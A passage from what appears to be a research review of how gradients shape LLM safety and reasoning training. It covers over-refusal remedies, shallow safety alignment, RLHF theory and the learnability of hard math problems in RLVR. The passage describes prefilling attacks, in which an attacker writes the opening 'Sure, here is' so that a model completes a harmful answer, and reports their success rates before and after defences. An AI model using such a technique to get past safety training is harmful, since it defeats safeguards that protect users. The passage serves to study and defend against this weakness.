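The role of the ten directions is also less clear than the proposition implies. Chen and colleagues expect R to be small because the refusal directions contain 82% to 89% of the squared length of ḡ. But the median ratio of A to |R| was only 1.16 to 1.25, so on a typical prompt the other directions mattered at least four fifths as much as these ten. There is decent evidence that harmful examples push look-alikes towards refusal, but weaker evidence that they do so mainly through a few directions.

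### What projection keeps and discards

The remedy, GOAL, trains on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with helpful answers, and 100 look-alikes with helpful answers. Before each update, it uses projection to remove the components along the ten refusal directions from the look-alikes' gradients.

In the example, projection turns the helpful gradient (1, 2) into (0, 2). An unprojected step on the helpful answer leaves the margin unchanged because it raises the refusal and the helpful answer equally. The projected step lowers the margin by 0.02, but it raises the helpful answer's log-probability by 0.04 instead of 0.05.

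In GOAL, Chen and colleagues leave the gradients of the harmful examples unchanged because those gradients teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They still raise the margin by 0.07, so projection does not block the spillover that Proposition 1 describes. It only makes the steps on the look-alikes counter that spillover more effectively.

Even that can fail, for example if g_ref were (0.5, 1). The component that projection removes would then favour the helpful answer, so removing it would leave the margin higher than an ordinary step would. In general, projection lowers the margin relative to an ordinary step only if, within the refusal directions, the inner product of g_ref and g_help exceeds the squared length of g_help. This held for 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes, so projection discarded useful signal on the other 24% to 30%. Checking this condition for each prompt during training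 would require an additional gradient, for a refusal that is not in the data.

GOAL also adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the final hidden states of prompts of the same type together and pushes those of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart. Chen and colleagues had found that the two types become harder to distinguish in the later layers of Llama 2 7B Chat. A simple classifier using the hidden states ranked a random harmful prompt above a random look-alike 86% of the time at layer 13, but only 68% at layer 29.

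The table gives results for the same model. Compliance is the average share of harmless look-alikes answered on five benchmarks, and safety is the share of safe answers to 516 harmful prompts:

| Training | Compliance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 99.8% |
| SFT on the same data | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| SFT with half the weight on harmful examples | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Projection only | 87.4% | 98.1% |
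| Contrastive loss only | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| GOAL | 90.9% | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary SFT on data that include correctly answered look-alikes. GOAL adds 5.4 points, about twice what its two parts add separately. GOAL also beat SFT on the two benchmarks that supplied no training prompts, by 97.0% to 92.3% on one and 90.2% to 88.1% on the other. Human raters judged answers to 200 look-alikes and counted 10% of GOAL's answers as refusals, against 21.5% of SFT's. On the newer Qwen3-8B, which already answered 92.7% of look-alikes before training, GOAL beat SFT by only 1.5 points.

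Halving the weight on harmful examples is the closest test of whether the size of their gradients matters. It raised compliance by 2 points and lowered safety by 10. The rise in compliance is consistent with the spillover explanation, but less refusal training should lead to fewer refusals under almost any explanation.

One control casts doubt on how much projection itself contributes. When Chen and colleagues removed ten random directions instead of the refusal directions, average compliance fell from 85.5% to 81.1%. This should have had almost no effect, because the added LoRA matrices must have more than a million parameters, and ten random directions in a space that large would contain less than a thousandth of one percent of a typical gradient's squared length. Either they drew the directions from a much smaller space or something else differed between the runs. Given this unexplained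 4.4-point drop, it is hard to conclude much from the 1.9-point gain from projection alone.

Removing refusal directions worked better than the other kinds of projection tested. Removing only the average harmful gradient gave 86.2%, and PCGrad, a general method for removing conflicts between the gradients of different tasks, gave 85.2%.

GOAL calculates the refusal directions once, before training, so they could become outdated as training proceeds. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, where fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakens a model's safety. They show that updates that start at right angles to safety-critical directions do not reliably stay that way under gradient descent. GOAL's runs lasted five epochs on 500 examples, which may be too short for this to matter much, but it could matter more in longer runs.

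### Most of the change is in the first few tokens

Gradients can also concentrate on certain token positions. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens of the answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. This pattern leaves models open to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, such as "Sure, here is". The model often continues from there and complies with a request it would otherwise have refused.

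In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain that the later tokens of a refusal have small gradients because the model already finds them likely before safety training. Given "I cannot help with", even a base model will usually finish the refusal. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predicted probabilities is at most a constant times √(2ε).

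Lyu and colleagues also measured next-token probabilities for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off. But they describe values of around 0.5 as high, and at 0.5 the bound is too loose to be useful. During SFT, a token with probability 0.5 still gets a logit gradient of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. Later tokens also far outnumber the opening ones. In a 100-token refusal with five opening tokens at 0.1 and the rest at 0.5, the later tokens would supply about 91% of the summed gradient magnitude.

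So the gradient on later tokens is probably smaller per token but not small in total. It may still have little effect if refusals are worded differently after the opening, because the later gradients would point in different directions, while the gradients on a shared first token add up. This is a guess, since Lyu and colleagues analyze the size of the gradient at each position, not how gradients combine across examples.

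For prefilling attacks, it matters more that when SFT uses only refusals, every later token it trains on follows the start of a refusal. No training response begins with "Sure, here is", so none directly trains the model to recover from that opening.

### No gradient once harm is decided

Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT on refusals, does let the model sample harmful openings. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the useful gradient can vanish there too. Young considers training that minimises

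λ × expected harm + KL divergence from the base model

where harm is a score from 0 to 1 for a complete answer, λ sets how much it counts, and KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the base model's. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then a sum over positions:

gradient = Σ_t E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ log π(y_t | earlier tokens) ) ]

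The second term in the covariance is the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen token more likely. The covariance is large if the choice of token strongly affects how harmful the answer will be, and zero if h_t is the same whichever token comes next.

Suppose an answer starts with "Sure" with probability 0.4 and with "Sorry" otherwise, and that harm is 1 for every answer starting with "Sure" and 0 for the rest. The score for the "Sure" logit is 0.6 when the answer starts with "Sure" and −0.4 when it starts with "Sorry". The covariance between harm and this score is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.4) × 0 = 0.24, so training lowers the logit. After "Sure", the expected harm is 1 whatever the next token is, so the second token gets no gradient. Young calls the last position that can still affect harm the "harm horizon".

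Real models rarely have an exact horizon, because they give every token some probability. Suppose instead that after "Sure" there is a 1% chance of "but", which turns the answer into a refusal. The gradients on the logits for "Sure" and "but" then have these sizes:

| Probability of "Sure" | Gradient at the first token | Gradient at the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.238 | 0.0040 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |

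The second gradient starts at a sixtieth of the first and nearly disappears as training makes "Sure" less likely, because the model then rarely samples an opening it could learn to recover from. Young also gives an upper limit on the gradient in such cases. The limit is lower at positions that explain less of the variance in harm. In this example, when "Sure" has a probability of 0.4, the first token explains 98% of that variance.

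The same conclusion follows from the optimal policy for this objective, which multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(−λ × harm) and rescales. If the first token determines the harm, every answer that starts with "Sure" gets the same factor, so the factor cancels after "Sure" and the policy continues exactly as the base model would. DPO's optimal policy has the same form, with an implicit reward in place of harm. But DPO's individual training steps do put gradient on later tokens, because they push down every token of a rejected harmful answer.

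Young's paper contains no experiments, and its assumptions are strong. The harm score is fixed and known, whereas real training uses a learned reward model that can be wrong. The analysis also considers one prompt at a time, and its main result about where training ends up assumes that each position has its own parameters. In a transformer, all positions share parameters, so a step that changes the first token also changes later ones. Young proves that these side effects are uncorrelated with harm beyond the horizon, but this is true almost by definition because nothing can correlate with harm that is already settled. Experiments would have to show whether the side effects help a real model recover. Young suggests measuring how often a model turns back to a refusal after harmful openings of different lengths.

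### Teaching the model to recover

Young proposes creating the missing gradient. Training would draw harmful openings from a separate distribution and, at every position, penalise the model for giving a low probability to tokens such as "Sorry" that signal a return to safety. Beyond the harm horizon, the ideal solution adds μγ^(t−1) to the log-odds of such a token at position t, where μ is the penalty strength and γ is a discount.

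With μ = 5 and no discount (γ = 1), the penalty raises a 1% probability of recovery to 60%. With γ = 0.9, the same probability rises to only about 2% at the twentieth token. If the base model would recover only once in a million times, the undiscounted penalty raises the probability to just 0.015%. Young acknowledges that the penalty required deep into a harmful answer may be impractically large, and that stopping midway is sometimes worse than finishing with added context.

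Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a different explanation for shallow alignment in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that the training signal decays along the answer because later tokens depend on longer contexts, while early tokens influence every later prediction. The point about context length is not convincing, because during SFT each token has its own loss term, and its gradient passes back through the same number of layers wherever the token is.

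They define a measure of gradient size at each position but do not report its values. They do report the KL divergence between the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B and its base model on harmful prompts, which fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 by the twentieth. This drop confirms the pattern Qi and colleagues found, but KL divergence measures how much the model changed rather than how much gradient it received, so the result fits all three explanations.

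Their remedy looks for tokens that the base model still favours more than the safety-trained model does in harmful contexts, and penalises the 100 with the largest differences. The model also learns from a teacher that exaggerates the changes safety training made. Prefilling attacks succeeded much less often afterwards:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
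| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

It is hard to tell why this works. The tokens the base model favours are mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, not harmful words, and these results do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the teacher.

A more direct test is to train on refusals that follow a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues proposed. In Bach and colleagues' comparison, this reduced successful prefilling attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat from 23.0% to 0.8%. The model could evidently learn to recover once it was trained on examples of recovery. Its earlier failure therefore came from a missing gradient, not from a large gradient on something it could not learn, so reducing the weight on high-loss examples would not have helped.

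Recovery training could bring back over-refusal, because it teaches the model to refuse in many more contexts. Bach and colleagues found little change in general knowledge and reasoning scores, but none of their benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

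## Mathematics problems that reinforcement learning barely improves

Chat models failed to recover from harmful openings because their training gave them no gradient for recovering. Mathematics problems test more directly whether a model can get a gradient on a hard example and still not learn it. A program can check each final answer, so researchers can tell when a model has succeeded and how much weight training gave to the success. On some hard problems, small language models occasionally found the right answer and earned a reward for it, but hardly improved.

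### How GRPO weights a rare success

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several rollouts for each problem. A program gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each rollout with its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by its advantage, so a positive advantage makes the rollout more likely.

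Suppose one rollout in a group of 8 is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. With four successes, each success has an advantage of 1. If all 8 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no gradient.

A rare success therefore has more weight than any other correct rollout, but the problem as a whole does not. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that a problem's total update is

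update = σ × (average gradient of correct rollouts − average gradient of incorrect rollouts)

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Hard problems also produce many groups with no successes. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 8 rollouts fail in 66% of groups. Averaged over all groups, the standard deviation of rewards within a group, σ, is 0.12 for this problem and 0.46 for one that the model solves half the time. The hard problem's average gradient is therefore about a quarter as large, unless the gradients of its correct and incorrect rollouts differ more.

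*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that dividing by a small σ can make gradients unstable. The variant Dr. GRPO skips this division, which changes σ to σ² in the update formula and gives hard problems an even smaller share of the gradient.

### Correct answers without much improvement

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, call a problem hard if the starting model solves it less than 10% of the time. They call a hard problem unlearnable if the trained model still solves it in less than 10% of 32 rollouts, even though at least one correct rollout came up during training. They trained each of three models three times with GRPO and counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed. The table gives shares of the hard problems:

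| Model | Training problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | No correct rollout in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | MATH, levels 1–4 | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | MATH, levels 3–5 | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | DeepScaleR | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% |

MATH is a standard collection of competition problems, and DeepScaleR is a larger set of about 40,000. The rows do not add up to 100% because results for the remaining problems differed between runs.

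Under this definition, a problem whose success rate rises from 2% to 9% still counts as unlearnable. With longer training, the reward on some of these problems rose sharply while accuracy on validation problems fell. This looks like the late memorisation seen in image classifiers.

### What the failed remedies rule out

To test whether a shortage of correct rollouts made some problems unlearnable, Chen and colleagues gave every problem the same mixture of one correct rollout and seven incorrect ones, replaying stored successes when new ones were missing. Each success then had an advantage of 2.65. The fixed mixture slowed learning on the learnable problems and did not help with the unlearnable ones.

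They also trained on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64. At a success rate of 5%, a group of that size lacks a correct rollout only 4% of the time. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, a group of 69 would provide 95% of the gradient that a group of unlimited size would. Reward still did not improve meaningfully after many passes over the problems.

GRPO has two safeguards that might limit how much a model learns from a rare correct answer. Clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its value at sampling, and a KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model. Both would limit learning most if correct answers to the unlearnable problems were unusually improbable. But the starting model gave these answers about the same likelihood as correct answers to other problems, and clipping affected all the groups about equally. Loosening the clipping limit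 or removing the KL penalty made no difference.

With SFT, the model does not have to find a correct answer itself. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5B model on 800 correct solutions from a 7B model, including 200 for unlearnable problems. The success rate rose on easy and learnable problems but not on unlearnable ones. This is surprising, because even a small model should eventually memorise 800 solutions. The result probably depends on how long the training lasted, but it suggests that the obstacle is not specific to reinforcement learning.

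Practice on related problems did not help much either. GPT-5 wrote five variants of each unlearnable problem and also broke it into subproblems. In one original problem, the task is to find the positive integer x that satisfies x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379², and a variant replaces 379 with 991. The model learned the subproblems more readily than the ordinary learnable problems, but improved only slightly on the originals. That improvement came after validation accuracy had levelled off, so it was probably overfitting. Training on all the other problems first and adding the unlearnable ones later also failed.

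### Gradients unlike those of other problems

Chen and colleagues then compared the gradients of 100 problems from each group. For each problem, they sampled 1,000 rollouts from the starting model and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of averages. Easy problems had very similar gradients, with cosines above 0.7 in the 0.5B model. The gradients of unlearnable problems did not resemble those of the other groups or one another. GPT-5's variants did not fix this, and the problem with 379² had a gradient similarity of only 0.30.

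Under the interference rule, gradients this dissimilar explain why training on other problems improves performance on unlearnable problems so little, but not why training on the unlearnable problems themselves also helps so little.

Bad reasoning behind correct answers may be part of the explanation. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning in correct rollouts from 0 to 5 and rated it lower for unlearnable problems than for learnable ones. The gap widened during training. In the problem for one poorly rated rollout, a boy earns $1 for his first hour of babysitting, $2 for the second and so on up to $6, after which the cycle restarts. The question is how much he earns in 39 hours. The model miscalculates the first eight hours' pay as $22, adds two invented payments of $11, and multiplies the total by 3 for no apparent reason, which happens to give the correct answer of $132.

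Rewarding a rollout that reaches the right answer by luck teaches the model a method that will almost always fail, so the reward acts like a wrong label. If each lucky answer comes from a different method, successive gradients on the same problem will point in different directions. This second point is a guess, because the gradients compared came from different problems, not from different successes on one problem.

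The gradients of correct and incorrect rollouts might also cancel. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because the two kinds of rollout had similar gradients on unlearnable problems throughout training. But they do not specify whether the gradients of incorrect rollouts include GRPO's minus sign. If they don't, the similarity is evidence for cancellation, because the update formula subtracts one gradient from the other and similar gradients leave a small difference.

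They conclude that the model represents these problems badly, and that reinforcement learning comes too late to fix this. They suggest mid-training, an extra stage of training on selected text before reinforcement learning, as a possible remedy. In two versions of Llama 3B mid-trained on 20 billion tokens, the gradients of hard problems were more similar to those of other problems than in the base model. This is encouraging, but they did not run reinforcement learning on these versions to see whether the hard problems became learnable.

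### Slow learning and unreliable labels

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, using 1,023 MATH problems and five training runs. They found that average reward on the problems labelled unlearnable did rise, by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 on learnable problems and 0.380 on easy ones. The 95% confidence interval for the unlearnable problems was 0.026 to 0.059, so their improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. These rates are approximate because a problem drops out of the average whenever its rollouts all succeed or all fail.

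The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Accuracy on a problem can improve at about a third of the normal rate and still end below 10%, so the replication supports the existence of a slow group but contradicts the claim that the group does not learn at all.

It also casts doubt on which problems belong to the group. When Chakma and colleagues tested every problem with 128 rollouts, 292 had success rates of 10% or less. The original rule excludes a problem if even one training run never produced a correct rollout for it, so adding runs excludes more problems. With five runs, the rule leaves 74 unlearnable problems. Applying it to single runs leaves 145 to 150, and excluding a problem only if all five runs failed to produce a correct rollout leaves 228. The original study used only three runs, so its list was presumably less distorted than the list of 74.

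Many problems were excluded by chance. The rule removed 218 problems for lack of a correct rollout, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts.

Sampling noise matters too. If a model solves a problem 12% of the time, a test with 32 rollouts will put it below the 10% threshold about 45% of the time. Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two lists of hard problems by dividing the number of problems on both lists by the number on at least one. Two tests of the same model with 32 rollouts each had an agreement of 0.80, not much higher than the 0.75 for models from different training runs. They then calculated how agreement should depend on the number of rollouts:

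| Rollouts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |

The predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts were recorded before the tests, and the measured agreement was about 0.03 higher than predicted both times. The figure for 242 rollouts is an extrapolation, and all of these numbers would change with a different model or set of problems.

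Noise also exaggerates the difference in gradient similarity. A hard problem yields fewer correct rollouts, so its average gradient is noisier, and noise lowers the cosine between two averages. In the replication, the median number of correct rollouts was 65 for easy problems and 8 for unlearnable ones. If the random part of each rollout's gradient had 20 times the squared length of the part that rollouts share, averaging 65 rollouts per problem would give 76% of the true cosine, while averaging 8 would give 29%.

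The gradients of easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable problems. When Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio dropped to 1.54. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had that many correct rollouts, and these were the easier ones, so 1.54 may be too low for the whole group. The original comparison should also have been less noisy, because it started with 1,000 rollouts per problem instead of 200. The difference therefore seems likely to be real, though it is probably smaller than first measured.

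The replication limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while the original allowed 5,120. A short limit affects hard problems most. Testing with the longer limit hardly changed which problems counted as hard, but Chakma and colleagues did not train with it, so the learning rates they measured might not hold for longer answers.

### Which problems and tasks have the largest gradients

Hard problems did not dominate training in the replication. When an unlearnable problem produced a gradient, GRPO's division by σ scaled it up by about 17% more than for an easy problem. But an unlearnable problem produced a gradient at only 2.1 steps per run on average, compared with 3.1 for a learnable problem and 5.3 for an easy one. Multiplying these counts by a typical σ suggests that an easy problem contributed about three times as much total gradient magnitude as an unlearnable one, assuming the differences between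 correct and incorrect gradients were equally long. Having few such steps cannot fully explain slow learning, because 35 of 156 slow problems had at least as many as the average learnable problem.

Removing hard problems also seems to matter little. Chakma and colleagues removed problems using two versions of the difficulty rule, which discarded 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy on held-out problems. The experiment was too small to measure so small a difference reliably, but it gives no sign that the hard problems were doing much harm.

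Large gradients are also a poor guide to learning when whole tasks are compared. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO on two mixtures of tasks. One combined programming, MATH, questions about financial reports, and a game in which the player reaches a target number by arithmetic. The other combined DeepScaleR, MATH and basic arithmetic. Each training example was equally likely to come from any task in its mixture.

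With Qwen 2.5 7B, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the MATH gradient, yet programming had one of the smallest gains in reward. In the second mixture, the squared gradient length for basic arithmetic, the easiest task, was up to 33 times that of the other tasks, but its reward rose the least in the second half of training. Wu and colleagues estimated these lengths from the last attention block only.

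If large gradients showed where a model could learn most, sampling those tasks more often should help. Wu and colleagues tried this, and average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons:

| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, sampling by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, sampling by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
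| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

They did not test the opposite correction, scaling down the large gradients. That experiment would be more useful to anyone who suspects that the imbalance is limiting improvement on the other tasks.

Neither average reward nor answer length nor the size of the advantages explained the differences between tasks, although larger advantages did go with larger gradients within a single task. The reward scheme may have contributed, because a wrong answer earned 0.1 if it was in the right format and 0 if it was badly formatted. If seven wrong answers had the right format and one did not, dividing by σ would give the badly formatted one an advantage of −2.65, the same as for one wrong answer alongside seven correct ones. Formatting could therefore produce large gradients that have little to do with mathematics or programming.

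### Training on hard problems alone

A model may learn to solve fewer hard problems when it also trains on easy ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on 256 problems that it almost never solved, with or without 256 easier ones. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on hard problems alone. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards.

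In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted MATH problems by their difficulty for Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The reward barely rose on the harder groups. But on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, training on hard problems slightly increased the share that the model could solve at least once in 128 tries, from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training on easy problems reduced it to 66.4%.

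When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved a growing number of the problems it originally could not solve, but its overall score fell because it was forgetting easier ones. The hard problems were therefore learnable to some extent, and the drop in score came from interference with what the model had already learned.

They attribute the slow start to how little reinforcement learning changes a model. A first-order approximation around the starting parameters closely matched the predictions of several models trained this way, but not those of models trained with SFT. If that approximation holds, gradients change little during training, so a problem whose gradient starts out unlike the others will stay that way. This fits the finding that unlearnable problems still had unusual gradients after 50 steps. The comparison with SFT is weaker evidence,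 because the SFT models may have had much more training.

### Partial solutions as hints

Problems with no correct rollouts need a different remedy, because GRPO gets no training signal from them. Making the model's answers more random does not seem to be enough. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for less predictable tokens and a looser clipping limit. Neither made more hard problems solvable than ordinary training did, and both made the model's choices increasingly random. Rewarding the model when at least one of several attempts succeeded did not help either.

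Training with hints works better. Qu and colleagues gave the model the first part of a human solution and told it to continue from there, while also training it on the same problems without the hint. They did not train it to reproduce the human text. When tested without hints, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems at least once in 16 attempts than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its best benchmark score was 58%, up from 48% before training.

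Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, show how hints restore the signal. Of 2,000 competition problems, Qwen3 1.7B failed 147 in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, it still failed more than 75% of those 147 in all 8 attempts. Zhu and Han also gave the untrained model part of a solution written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model. Without a hint, the untrained model solved 2.2% of the 147 problems at least once in 8 attempts. With a quarter of the solution it solved 34.0%, and with half it solved 53.6%.

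Their method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum, sets a maximum hint length for each problem, which starts at the full solution. At each visit it picks a random length from zero up to the maximum. If at least half the rollouts succeed, that length becomes the new maximum. Failures never lengthen the hint, so the training gradually shifts towards solving the problem unaided. Zhu and Han trained on 128 of the failed problems and tested without hints:

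| Training | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| SFT on the 128 full solutions | 39.8% |
| GRPO on all 2,000 problems | 44.3% |
| Hints on 128 problems | 47.3% |

The model learned much more from the solutions as hints than as SFT targets. It is less clear that the difficulty of the problems mattered, because the comparison doesn't include a run that gave solutions as hints on 128 ordinary problems. The method also needs a stronger model or a person to write the solutions.

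Other methods differ mainly in when they give hints and how long the hints are. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts hint length to keep the success rate near 50%, where σ is largest. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only when every rollout in a group fails. With any hint, the model may learn to finish a solution it is given but remain unable to start one itself. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a second model to write hints and scores them partly by whether the improvement carries over to the problem without the hint. Developers of large models also use hints, and the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes partial hints that shrink as training proceeds.

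In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), adaptive hints doubled the success rate on the hardest set of problems, but only from 0.7% to 1.4%. On the other sets, the rate rose by 1% to 8% in relative terms.

All these methods are designed mainly for problems with few or no correct rollouts, but Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems already had some. Hints could still help on those problems by replacing lucky reasoning with sound reasoning, but nobody seems to have tested this. SFT on correct solutions to the same problems failed, which is a reason to doubt that hints would work, although in Zhu and Han's experiment hints succeeded where SFT had achieved little.
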